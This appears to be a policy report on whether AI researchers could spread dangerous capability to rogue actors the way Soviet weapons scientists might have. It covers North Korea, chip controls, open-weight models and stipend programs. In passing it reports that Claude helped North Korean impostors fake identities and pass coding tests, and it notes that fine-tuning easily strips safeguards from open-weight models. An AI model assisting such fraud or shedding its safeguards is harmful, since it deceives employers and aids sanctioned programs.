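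A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, close accounts and keep records of what customers do. It loses that control if someone steals the model's weights or if it releases them for anyone to download. When a model can do much of a researcher's work, anyone with a copy of the weights also has a substitute for some of the staff they would otherwise need to hire.

Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models. If these models trail American ones by seven months in research ability as well as on tests, an outsider in October 2026 could have downloaded something like the agents OpenAI had in March, with a success rate closer to 23 percent than to 46 percent. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI's agents used the company's own tools and code, which an outsider would not have, and because the lag in research ability may differ from the lag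 in test scores.

Allison and Herzog make a similar argument about nuclear weapons. They think AI may soon replace some of the skilled people a weapons program needs, because it could explain the practical steps that used to require an experienced colleague. This could happen without any company training a model for bomb design. Companies want general-purpose models to be good at mathematics, programming and science because those skills sell, and some of the same skills apply to weapons.

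Allison and Herzog also report a more skeptical view from Montgomery, who has suggested that states may have trouble fitting AI and other new technologies into their nuclear programs, as they did with earlier equipment. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is different because it spreads quickly and people already use it in ordinary work. Their argument is mostly about what could happen. They built a mathematical model of the contest between hiding and detecting a weapons program, but they chose its starting values (20 for hiding and 50 for detection) as plausible assumptions, so the model cannot show whether or when AI will replace a weapons expert.

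The case for substituting AI agents for human experts is stronger in AI research than in bomb building. An agent can write code, run it and measure the result on a computer, while a bomb program needs people to machine metal and handle explosives. Hendrycks and colleagues expect large numbers of capable agents to rival a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor." But each agent needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments, so an actor with very few chips could run only a few agents, however good the copied model was.

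## What a rogue actor could do with hired AI researchers

Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but had too few engineers to make them work. A rogue actor that hired AI researchers might have the opposite problem, with plenty of skilled people and almost no chips. Hired researchers would spread dangerous capability, as governments feared weapons scientists would, only if rogue actors wanted advanced AI, were held back mainly by a shortage of people to build it, and could recruit those people. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from North Korea, because its government talks openly about AI and several research groups watch it closely.

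### What rogue actors want from AI

In September 2026 Kim Jong Un spent three days touring munitions factories and called for more modern weapons, partly through AI and automation (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). A month later the education chiefs of North Korea and Russia agreed to expand exchanges in AI (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*). The first account comes from state media, which would be unlikely to portray Kim as uninterested in new technology, but the interest seems real.

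It is less clear that North Korea wants to build a leading model. NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* argues that the government treats AI as a tool of national development. According to *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), from 38 North, a research group at the Stimson Center in Washington, the country's early AI work mostly aimed to automate farms and factories that were short of labor and materials. The country has since experimented with autonomous weapons and attack drones. These projects need competent engineers, but not someone who has managed a training job on tens of thousands of chips.

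There is less evidence about terrorists. Islamic State supporters have published propaganda with AI-generated newsreaders. American investigators said that the men behind two bombings in 2025, outside a Las Vegas hotel and at a fertility clinic in California, had asked publicly available AI chatbots about explosives. There is no well-documented case of an extremist group recruiting a researcher from a leading AI company, although a group that had done so would have good reason to hide it.

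### The people North Korea already has

Judged by published papers, North Korea has very few AI researchers. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searched a database of scientific papers for about 800 technical terms and found 161 North Korean publications from 2017 to 2023, compared with about 860,000 from China. North Korea ranked 145th out of 160 countries, near Togo and Swaziland.

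The count is a poor guide to what North Korean engineers can do. It leaves out the country's own journals, and some of the search terms are statistical methods that researchers use in many other fields. A state that wants to keep its work secret also has little reason to publish it abroad.

The papers are more useful as evidence of how North Koreans learn. They had co-authors in at least 12 countries, although the UN Security Council banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea in November 2016. About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors. One of these, from a project that may have begun before the ban, was published in 2017 and used a neural network to control a type of electric motor for industrial robots. A North Korean author had earned a doctorate at the Chinese university where a co-author taught. 38 North found no sign that these collaborations had direct military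 uses but warned that the tacit knowledge they passed on could be used in military work.

South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy studied publications from North Korean universities. According to a 2026 Human Rights Foundation newsletter (HRF), the institute found that North Korea can probably now make working systems for face recognition, speech synthesis, voice analysis and tracking objects in video. The institute had earlier said that North Koreans had worked since the late 1990s on algorithms that need little power or data, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025). University papers tend to report successes, so the systems may work less well than the papers suggest. Still, North Korea seems to have some experience to build on, much of it in getting results from weak hardware.

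### Recruiting by applying for jobs

A researcher at a leading American company has little obvious reason to move to Pyongyang, and would be breaking the law by working for the North Korean government. But North Korea could gain AI expertise through its own remote workers, who get jobs under false identities. 38 North reports that some of them have permission to steal intellectual property, and that some seek AI jobs because they can learn at work and get access to proprietary technology. North Korea's military intelligence agency has reportedly set up an AI unit, Research Center 227, near the universities that train its technical staff, where returning workers could pass on what they have learned.

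A North Korean worker got an interview with an AI organization through a genuine recruiter in Florida. The worker copied the interview's live subtitles into a language model and used its replies to answer the technical questions. That day, about 20 other companies showed interest in the worker for AI jobs. This account is based on one investigator's unpublished notes from March 2025. Showing interest is also far from offering a job, and many jobs in "AI development" involve ordinary programming with no access to a leading model.

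The workers may also learn less than their job titles suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude had helped North Koreans invent identities, pass coding tests and do the technical work after they were hired. People who rely on a model to do their job get less practice. They could still copy files, so the scheme is probably better for stealing information than for training experts.

Sanctioned states can also exchange people openly, as in the agreement with Russia, though Russia may not have much to teach. The technology entrepreneur Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, writes that about a million people left Russia within months of the 2022 invasion, including many of its most skilled, and that the country is badly behind in chips, data centers and models. His essay is strongly critical of Russia throughout, but Russia's absence from the leading AI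 developers supports his claim that it is behind. A Russian university could still teach North Koreans a good deal about ordinary machine learning.

### Are chips like plutonium?

A nuclear program without plutonium could not overcome its main obstacle by hiring more experts, and the remaining question is whether an AI program could. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium," for three main reasons. Chips are hard to make and come from a concentrated supply chain. They are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and customs officers can stop them. And the amount of compute strongly affects what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield.

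For the last point they cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. Compute clearly matters, but the correlation exaggerates its separate effect, because the models with the most compute were usually also the newest, with better methods and data. The comparison also uses a logarithmic scale, on which a model that needed three times as much compute as another for the same result would sit only slightly off the line.

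Meta described 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which is about 885,000 days of work for a single chip. An actor with 100 similar chips would need 24 years to do the same amount of computing. If it hired twenty excellent researchers who doubled the efficiency of the training, it would still need 12 years to produce a model comparable to one from 2024. Renting 16,384 chips for 54 days would cost about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. A rich criminal group might find the money, but it would also need a company willing to rent that many chips to an unknown customer.

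*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that AI has no input that governments can keep from others the way they can with plutonium. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China despite export controls, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware.

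The last objection is a strong one over a period of years. Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for three years, the 24-year job on 100 chips would take about 13 months. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and an isolated developer would have to learn the new methods as others found them. Even so, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has never fallen at a comparable rate. A chip shortage can therefore keep a rogue actor behind the leaders without keeping a given level of ability out of reach forever.

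North Korea's experience weakens the argument that smuggling defeats chip controls. According to HRF, its researchers mostly rely on chips from 2016 to 2018 and smuggled secondhand ones. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that South Korean authorities had seen only three semiconductor plants operating in North Korea. Controls that fail against China, which has money and many trading partners, may still work fairly well against a poor and isolated buyer. However, North Korea's military may have better chips than the universities whose papers outsiders can read.

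Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept part of the comparison. They agree that chips, like enriched uranium, are a finite physical input, and they put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds. But they object that uses of AI are harder to tell apart. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors can enforce a line between civilian and weapons use. AI has no such line, because the same model might help one person design a drug and another design a poison, and the data center running it would look the same in both cases.

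Horowitz and Kahn add that owning even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A rogue actor with a few old chips can therefore run a small model that is of some use, whereas a country with half the plutonium for a bomb has no bomb. But the small model won't give the actor anything like the standing of a nuclear power.

The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that people can copy a finished model, while each new bomb needs its own plutonium. A developer may use tens of thousands of chips to train a model, but someone who downloads the weights can run even a very large one on a server with about eight advanced chips, and a small one on a good desktop computer. Chips are therefore a severe limit on training a leading model but a much weaker limit on using someone else's.

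### Open-weight models as a substitute for experts

North Korea's first known chatbot was probably built on a foreign open-weight model. A university institute and a software company made the chatbot, "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom", and exhibited it in Pyongyang in October 2026. State television showed it the next month. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English, and an on-screen notice tells users not to ask about politics. Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), a Reuters report, gives 38 North's judgment, based on the television footage, that the underlying model was more likely an American or Chinese open-weight one, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than one developed entirely in North Korea. Using an open-weight model would make sense for a country with few chips.

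Hackers seem to have made the same choice. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians said that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, had set up software to run existing AI models on its own computers and search documents with them. Aaj News' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026), also from Reuters, notes that nobody had independently verified the findings. The programs Genians named include Ollama and GPT4All, which hobbyists download for free. Running a model this way keeps stolen documents away from American AI companies that might notice them, and a capable programmer can learn to do it without a leading researcher's help.

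How much a rogue actor gains depends on how good the free models are. In mid-2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that HRF described as extremely close to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at complex coding tasks. Coding is only one kind of ability, and HRF has reason to be enthusiastic because it promotes private AI tools for dissidents. Epoch AI's more careful estimate is that Chinese models lag by seven months on average, though this covers closed models as well as open ones.

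Even with a seven-month lag, a rogue actor would have a far better model than it could train itself, and it would get the developers' work for free. DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists about 200 authors. A rogue actor trying to hire a team of that size would almost certainly attract attention, but it can download the team's model without contacting any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues think publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because released weights can't be taken back.

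### A terrorist or criminal group

A terrorist group could not train a leading model, even with twenty hired experts. It has no data center, and it could not build or rent a large enough one without being noticed. The experts might train a small model on rented chips, but it would almost certainly be worse than models the group could download.

One expert would help more with adapting an open-weight model. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a relatively small set of examples, can change how it behaves. Klyman and Piliero point out that it can also remove safeguards easily and cheaply. An experienced engineer could choose a suitable model and avoid common mistakes, but the group would not need someone from a leading company, because many thousands of people have this skill. Nineteen more experts would add little to the model itself. They could be useful to a criminal group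 running several kinds of fraud at once, but a terrorist cell would find them expensive to support and hard to hide.

Most of the danger would come from knowledge already in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do much more harm with AI guidance, and note that some models without safeguards already outscore experts on virology tests. In June 2025 Horowitz and Kahn were unsure whether such risks were real, and compared AI's contribution to having more physics PhDs. Models have improved much since then, so the risk is now harder to dismiss. But a good test score does not show that a novice could follow the advice in a laboratory, where Aum's trained members failed with biological weapons. A group that lacks a skilled person is more likely to need a biologist than an AI researcher.

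### An isolated state

North Korea has more to offer an expert. It has universities, thousands of trained programmers, money from cybercrime and a government that can order people to work together. A single specialist in large training jobs would still be mostly wasted there. Twenty could plan a data center, write the software, train local staff and perhaps produce a respectable model of modest size, but they could not make up for tens of thousands of missing chips. If North Korea later obtained the chips from smugglers or a friendly government, such a team could save it years, as foreign help probably did for Iran's nuclear program.

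Hired people could make the most difference by adapting open-weight models. One good engineer could help a hacking unit get more out of its old hardware, or warn a weapons institute against an approach that had failed elsewhere. Twenty could work in several institutes at once and train successors who would stay after the foreigners left. Competent engineers from China or Russia would be enough, even if they were not famous researchers, and an official exchange could supply them without secret recruiting.

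Iran would probably gain less from twenty hires, because it has more engineers and more contact with foreign universities. It also has a drone industry. Ferguson expects many second-tier powers to acquire significant forces of AI-guided drones, since drone designs, chips and open models are widely available and fairly easy to hide. But he also thinks AI strongly favors major powers, because large drone forces will depend on enormous data centers. If he is right about both, hired experts could help Iran become more dangerous to its neighbors without bringing it close to American or Chinese capabilities.

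### A major power with its own laboratories

China, by contrast, has the chips, laboratories and experienced teams to use a leading researcher's rarest knowledge at once. Suppose a recruit knows an unpublished method for training the same model with a fifth less computing. For a company with 100,000 chips, that is like getting 25,000 more, while an actor with 100 chips gains the equivalent of only 25.

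One recruit could therefore save a Chinese laboratory months of expensive experiments, if the method was new to it. Twenty recruits from one company could bring most of a research program with them. These recruits would add almost nothing to China's ability to adapt open-weight models, since Chinese companies make many of the best ones. Much of this recruiting would be ordinary hiring. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and some of them will take jobs in China for personal and professional reasons.

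Weapons scientists were also more useful to an employer that already had a program, but that employer could be an isolated state such as Iran. In AI, the employers that would gain most from a leading researcher are the major powers and the companies in them, which are not rogue actors. The claim that AI researchers are a comparable proliferation channel is least plausible for a terrorist group trying to train its own model and most plausible for an isolated state that wants to adapt existing models. The useful recruits for such a state are mostly ordinary engineers.

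### Weapons scientists and AI researchers compared

| | Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s | Researchers at leading AI companies in 2026 | How alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | Perhaps 30,000–75,000 senior scientists | No agreed count; one leading model can involve hundreds of people | Both uncertain, and both depend on whom one counts |
| Pay | Often under $100 a month, and late | Among the highest of any employees | Opposite |
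| Employer | State institutes with collapsing budgets | Mostly private companies competing for staff | Different |
| State control | Closed cities, secrecy rules, some limits on travel | Few limits on changing jobs or traveling; trade secret and export laws apply | Much weaker for AI |
| Tacit knowledge | Years of practice beside experienced colleagues | Important in large training jobs, but software and AI agents do a growing share | Partly alike |
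| Limiting input | Plutonium or enriched uranium for a nuclear bomb; much less of an obstacle for chemical and biological weapons | Tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model; a few to run a copy | Alike for training, unlike for use |
| Visibility | Colleagues noticed emigration; advice and copied documents were hard to detect | Job changes are often public; remote workers under false names and copied files are hard to detect | Fairly alike |

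## Could stipends or grants keep AI researchers from rogue actors?

Redirection could work in the 1990s because former Soviet weapons scientists were poor, officials knew roughly which institutes employed them, and their governments let foreigners pay them. A few thousand dollars a year was a useful supplement to a scientist's pay. Most scientists also wanted to stay at home, so a modest grant could compete with a much larger offer from abroad.

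Few people in AI meet all of these conditions. The researchers a funder could most easily list are rich. Engineers poor enough to want a stipend are too numerous to list, and some live under governments that would never let them accept one.

### The conditions applied to AI

Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent about £2.3 million on each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, 2026). IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian article, puts the 2024 average at £1.1 million and notes that AI researchers are paid the most. The London office also employs sales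 and government affairs staff, so its leading researchers probably earn more than the average. People with such incomes don't need a grant to support their families.

Officials could probably list the leading AI researchers more easily than they could list weapons scientists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up about 2,700 named contributors to six recent models and allowed for companies that don't publish contributor lists. They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to the leading models. An Amazon research executive they cite would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model.

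Such a list would go out of date quickly. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) cites figures in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years, partly because the company had recently hired so many. By contrast, families at Chelyabinsk-70 had worked in the same closed city for generations.

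An isolated state that wants to adapt an open-weight model could also hire from a far larger group. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Most of them couldn't do the work well, but the state would need only a few who could. If one engineer refused, a recruiter could ask another, which was much harder for someone recruiting plutonium specialists.

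The host government may also be the rogue actor. In 1992 the Russian government stopped missile engineers from leaving for North Korea, but a program for AI engineers in Tehran or Pyongyang would need permission from the government it was trying to keep them from helping. Sanctions would also make it hard to pay them. Researchers in California and London are easy to pay but don't need the money.

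There is no well-documented case of a rogue actor making an offer to a leading AI researcher, so nobody knows what a stipend would have to compete with. North Korea earns enough from cybercrime that it could perhaps pay one person $1.2 million a year. But taking the job would mean living in Pyongyang and risking prison afterward, which would probably deter a well-paid researcher more than a stipend could.

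### What a competitive stipend would cost

In 2001 the science centers paid senior scientists about five times the average Russian wage. AI researchers at leading companies already earn many times the average wage, so the closest equivalent is a stipend worth five times their current pay. That would cost far more per researcher than the centers' stipends did, and nobody has proposed it.

| Yearly payment | Per person | For 5,000 people |
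|---|---|---|
| Average staff cost at Anthropic, reported November 2026 | $1.2 million | $6 billion |
| Five times that | $6 million | $30 billion |
| Average staff cost at OpenAI's British company in 2025 | $3.06 million | $15.3 billion |
| Five times that | $15.3 million | $76.5 billion |

The ISTC (2025) reports that it has raised more than $1.5 billion and supported more than 85,000 scientists over three decades, or about $17,600 per scientist. This average is crude because it includes money that did not go to research grants and people who worked for only a few days.

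A stricter count of weapons scientists would raise the average spending per person. A Pentagon agency credits Nunn–Lugar with employing 22,000 of them, according to *International Collaboration to Strengthen Domestic Critical Minerals Efforts*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). If the ISTC had spent its entire $1.5 billion on that many people, each would have received about $68,000. That would cover an average Anthropic employee for three weeks, while the lower average of $17,600 would cover about five days.

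These figures rule out paying researchers at leading companies to turn down offers. Helping people who have lost their jobs would be much cheaper. An unemployed engineer might accept $60,000 a year, and $1.5 billion would pay for 25,000 years of work at that rate.

### Who might need a stipend

Several groups meet more of the conditions than staff at leading companies do. The ratings in this table are rough judgments, since nobody has surveyed these groups.

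| Group | Need for money | Can a funder find and pay them? | Value to a rogue actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Iran or North Korea | Often high | Hardly, because of their governments and sanctions | High, but their own government can already employ them |
| AI engineers who have left Russia or Iran | Varies | Yes, if they live in a cooperative country | Moderate |
| Ukrainian drone engineers after the war | Could be high | Yes, through Kyiv | High for military uses |
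| Dismissed or unpaid academics | Moderate to high | Yes | Usually modest |
| Laid-off staff of leading AI companies | Low at first | Yes | High for a state with many chips, otherwise modest |

Ukraine's situation may be the closest to that of 1992. The war has given many of its engineers practice in making drones navigate and find targets with cheap hardware, which is the kind of AI skill an isolated state can use. When the fighting ends, the army and its suppliers will probably need fewer of these engineers. The Kyiv center could support them, since it already has experience paying scientists.

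But the comparison has limits. Ukraine will want to keep many of these engineers for its own defense, as Russia kept many of its weapons designers. Few would want to work for Iran or North Korea, because both supplied Russia with weapons during the war. A criminal group that hid its identity might have more success recruiting them.

Some of the million or so people who left Russia after 2022 now live in countries that the ISTC serves, such as Kazakhstan and Armenia. The center lists "AI readiness" among its fields, along with biosafety and nuclear safety, so it could plausibly run projects for unemployed AI engineers there, though its AI work is now mostly meant to help countries use the technology. Many emigrants who left because of the war would probably refuse to work for Iran anyway, and some would rather have a visa to a richer country than a grant.

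American academics have also lost research money. The economist Ina Ganguli, who studied the Soros grants, said in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether this would cause a brain drain, according to the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Will cuts in science funding and immigration crackdowns spur a U.S. brain*. She mentioned the departure of two Nobel Prize-winning economists for Switzerland as a possible early sign. Their move may hurt American universities but does not help a rogue actor.

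Academics can have valuable ideas without a large computing budget. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips to work out about half of the new methods in two leading models. But academics usually publish such ideas, so North Korean engineers could still read a professor's papers even if a grant kept the professor at a university.

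Staff laid off by a leading company know more that isn't public, but most of them also have savings and can find other employers. The exception might be someone who leaves angry or whom the company considers a security risk, and an angry person may want something other than money.

### A collapse in AI spending

Weapons scientists all became poor at the same time because they had depended on a single employer, the Soviet state. AI researchers have many employers, so it would take a shock to the whole industry to impoverish many of them at once.

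宁 argues that the highest salaries depend on how much cash the large technology companies have. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centers, chips and other long-term assets in 2026, over 70 percent more than the year before. Amazon's spending was about to exceed the cash its business brought in. While companies spend on this scale, a researcher who prevents one failed training run can save them millions of dollars. 宁 thinks pay could fall quickly if, in the same quarter, capital spending began to shrink, cash flow stayed negative, borrowing slowed, and lenders demanded more interest for the risk.

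Much of the researchers' wealth would also be at risk. OpenAI's British company awarded its staff £168 million in shares in 2025 and paid them £87 million in salaries. Even if the shares became worthless, the average employee would still have earned about £790,000, roughly twenty times the British median for full-time work. In a crash many would lose their salaries too, and employees of smaller companies might have little to fall back on. 宁 notes that when a large company hires a start-up's leading researchers instead of buying the start-up, the ordinary employees' stock options can become worthless.

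A collapse of the AI industry would probably still leave AI researchers much better off than Soviet weapons scientists were. Banks, hospitals and ordinary software companies can use people who know machine learning, whereas few businesses needed someone who could design a warhead. The greater danger might come from the hardware. Bankrupt companies would sell or rent out their chips cheaply, which might make it easier for rogue actors to get compute, and a lack of compute limits them more than a lack of experts does. Governments that wanted to prevent proliferation after a crash might do better to track or buy the chips than to pay the engineers.

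### A legal pause

A law could make researchers' skills much harder to sell. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which includes AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal agency set safety rules. Some violators could face up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature.

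*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, lists no grants, retraining or other support for researchers who would lose their work. The omission is understandable, since highly paid AI staff are not obvious candidates for public help. Several support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, and they presumably wouldn't need payment to obey it.

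Scher informally estimates that an international ban would cut work on leading AI systems to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative. If the number of researchers fell in proportion, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 at top companies would carry on in secret. People who risked prison to continue would probably care a great deal about the work, so a stipend might do little to change their minds. It could do more for colleagues who would rather obey the law but are running out of savings.

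Under a ban, the employers to worry about would also be different. Scher worries about secret government projects, existing AI companies and ideologically motivated academics. A secret project in China or the United States could make better use of a displaced researcher than North Korea could, so the strongest reason to pay researchers would be to keep them away from major powers rather than rogue actors.

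### What existing proposals offer displaced researchers

No one appears to have published a proposal for an ISTC for AI researchers, or for a version of Nunn–Lugar that would pay them. Hendrycks and colleagues used Nunn–Lugar as a precedent for securing chips. The commentary on the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues comes closest to suggesting payments.

Their treaty would ban much of the research that could lead to superintelligence. Each country would keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punish those who broke the ban. The United States and China could interview researchers, monitor whether and where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Another version, *Article IX*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also monitor researchers' whereabouts. Neither version includes a stipend.

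In the commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the ISTC "shows the potential of incentives as a complement to penalties" for experts whom the treaty might leave unemployed. They also cite it as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, but it is a weak one because the center checked only the hours it paid for. It is a much better precedent for paying researchers, which the treaty leaves out. When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, they acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

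Scher's later catalog of 28 ways to verify a ban also leaves out paying researchers to do other work, but it includes rewards for whistleblowers. These would be modeled on an American program that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects. That program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, more than the ISTC has raised in its history.

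Rewards for information have an advantage over stipends when a government has little idea which researchers might sell their skills. The government pays only for information that proves useful, so it doesn't have to guess in advance who is tempted. But rewards work only if a colleague notices something and is willing to report it, and an engineer who secretly advises a foreign client from home may have no such colleague.

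Commenters on the online forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggested that AI companies keep a plan for moving staff to other roles, offer paid time off during a pause, and pay mostly in cash. Staff paid largely in shares have a financial reason to oppose a pause, since it would probably lower the shares' value. Cash would reduce that conflict of interest and give staff savings to live on if they lost their jobs.

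Other forum posts propose paying exceptional people to make AI safer. *Recruit the world's best for AGI alignment* suggests offering top mathematicians and programmers about $5 million for a year's work. At that price, the ISTC's $1.5 billion would pay for 300 people for one year. In *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a discussion about paying leading AI developers to switch to safety research, one commenter warned that a thousand of them might convince themselves they had solved the problem. Neither proposal is about rogue actors, but the warning applies to any grant with a vague goal. The science centers partly avoided this risk by requiring a detailed work plan and checking timesheets and results.

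### Money that already exists

Governments and companies already fund AI research in ways that could help some displaced researchers. The *Research and Teach AI* page on a US government website describes two-year fellowships that give science entrepreneurs a stipend, mentoring and laboratory access. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Anthropic's fellowship program both pay people to do supervised research for several months. Because these programs select promising applicants, they might reject a mediocre engineer with dangerous knowledge and accept an excellent one who would never have worked for a rogue actor.

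Computing time may be more useful than salary to an academic who has lost funding. Unlike cash, it leaves records that a funder can check, and the funder can withdraw it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is setting up a program called AI Forge with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to give university projects on national security problems funding, access to leading models and large computing resources. But a program that helps universities do military AI research would be an odd way to redirect people into civilian work, and many foreign engineers probably could not take part.

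The U.S. Department of State's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund pays organizations to carry out projects, including work on chemical and biological AI models. Its purpose is closest to that of the science centers, but it was not set up to pay individual AI researchers. None of these programs assesses whether an applicant would otherwise have sold dangerous skills. A new program could borrow their contracts and computing arrangements, but it would need its own rules for choosing people.

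### A design for a small program

A stipend program for AI researchers would probably make sense only after a shock, and only for people who had lost their income. Governments could prepare one in advance at the Kyiv or Astana center, so that it did not take two years to open as the Moscow center had. It might work as follows:

1. Applicants would need at least a year's experience in one of a few listed kinds of work, such as training large models, adapting them for sensitive uses, or building AI guidance for drones. They would have to have gained it before a date that had already passed when the program was announced. Payroll records or named contributions to a published model would serve as proof.
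2. They would have to have lost most of their income and live in a country that had agreed to the program.
3. Recipients would spend at least half their time on an approved civilian project, such as testing hospital software for security flaws or adapting an existing model to identify crop diseases. The program would not fund new methods for training more capable models.
4. The program would pay each person directly, at the local rate for an experienced engineer, and provide computing time on machines it could monitor.
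5. Recipients would declare any other paid work. They would lose the grant if they hid a client or worked for anyone under sanctions.
6. A grant would last one year, with one possible renewal, and would end early if the recipient found a regular job. The whole program would close after three years unless its funders voted to continue it.

Suppose the program had 500 places and paid an average of $40,000 a year, or $20 million in total. Computing time worth $10,000 per person would add $5 million, and staff and audits perhaps another $5 million. This hypothetical budget of $30 million a year is about what the ISTC paid its participants in 2001, before adjusting for inflation. Engineers in rich countries would cost more.

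Auditors could arrive without the weeks of notice that the science centers gave, and they could use AI tools to check code and computing records for prohibited work. They still could not see what recipients did on private computers. The program could at least ask recipients to report their employment for two years afterward, which the science centers never required.

If more people qualified than the program could fund, it could choose among similar applicants by lottery. Researchers could then compare the later jobs and attitudes of winners and losers to see whether the funding changed them. This would give much better evidence than the survey of Russian scientists did. A lottery would turn down some people who might be dangerous, but a program with too few places would have to do that anyway.

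The program should also close early if human researchers stop being a limiting factor. Scher argues that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will need only compute.

### How the design could fail

Most of the money would go to people who posed no risk. Suppose that 1 percent of the 500 recipients would otherwise have worked for a rogue actor, and that a grant halved this risk, as a generous reading of the Russian survey would suggest. The program would then stop two or three people a year, at about $12 million each. If the share were only 0.1 percent, the cost would rise to $120 million per person.

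Whether that is worth paying depends on how easily the rogue actor could find someone else. Within weeks, it could probably replace an engineer who fine-tunes open-weight models, so stopping one would achieve very little. A specialist in very large training jobs would be harder to replace, but also less useful to a state with few chips. The program would be most valuable for people with rare skills that a poorly equipped employer could still use, such as drone engineers with battlefield experience. There may be too few of them to fill 500 places.

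Stipends could also subsidize dangerous work. The design reduces this risk by paying people who have lost their jobs and so have no employer that could use the grant in place of wages. The risk would be greater at a university or institute that also did military research. The project might also keep a recipient's skills current, and experience adapting a model for hospitals could be useful to a hacking unit. Requiring projects to use existing models would limit what recipients learned, but it could make the work too dull for the best researchers, a concern Avrorin raised at Chelyabinsk-70.

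Some applicants would exaggerate the danger they posed. If the program favored people with offers from Iran, engineers would have a reason to seek or invent such offers. The program should therefore judge applicants only on their past work and lost income, and ignore what they said about their offers and intentions. People who received a suspicious offer could report it separately and earn a reward if investigators confirmed it.

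Records of past work are also easier to check than the certificates that host governments gave the science centers. But relying on work records would exclude self-taught engineers and freelancers who had no employer to vouch for them, and an isolated state looking for someone to adapt an open-weight model might well hire those people.

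## Visas, secrecy rules and other ways to limit the flow

Stipends can influence only experts who need money and whom a funder can find. Governments and employers can also offer experts visas, forbid them to leave, restrict what their colleagues may tell foreigners, or control what each employee sees. Governments tried versions of all these measures with weapons scientists, and governments or AI companies now use most of them on AI researchers.

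| Measure | Whom it reaches | Who bears most of the cost | Main weakness against a rogue actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend or grant | Experts who need money and whose government allows the payments | The funder, for as long as it pays | The recipient can still advise a client in secret |
| Visa | Experts willing to emigrate | The home country, which loses them | Few people can use it |
| Limits on telling foreigners | Foreign staff without permanent residence | Employers and the foreign staff | Impostors and published research escape it |
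| Exit control | People the state knows to hold secrets | The experts and sometimes their families | Files and online advice still cross the border |
| Vetting and limited access | Staff of companies that have secrets | Employers, in money and slower work | It does nothing about people who work elsewhere |

### Visas for Soviet weapons scientists

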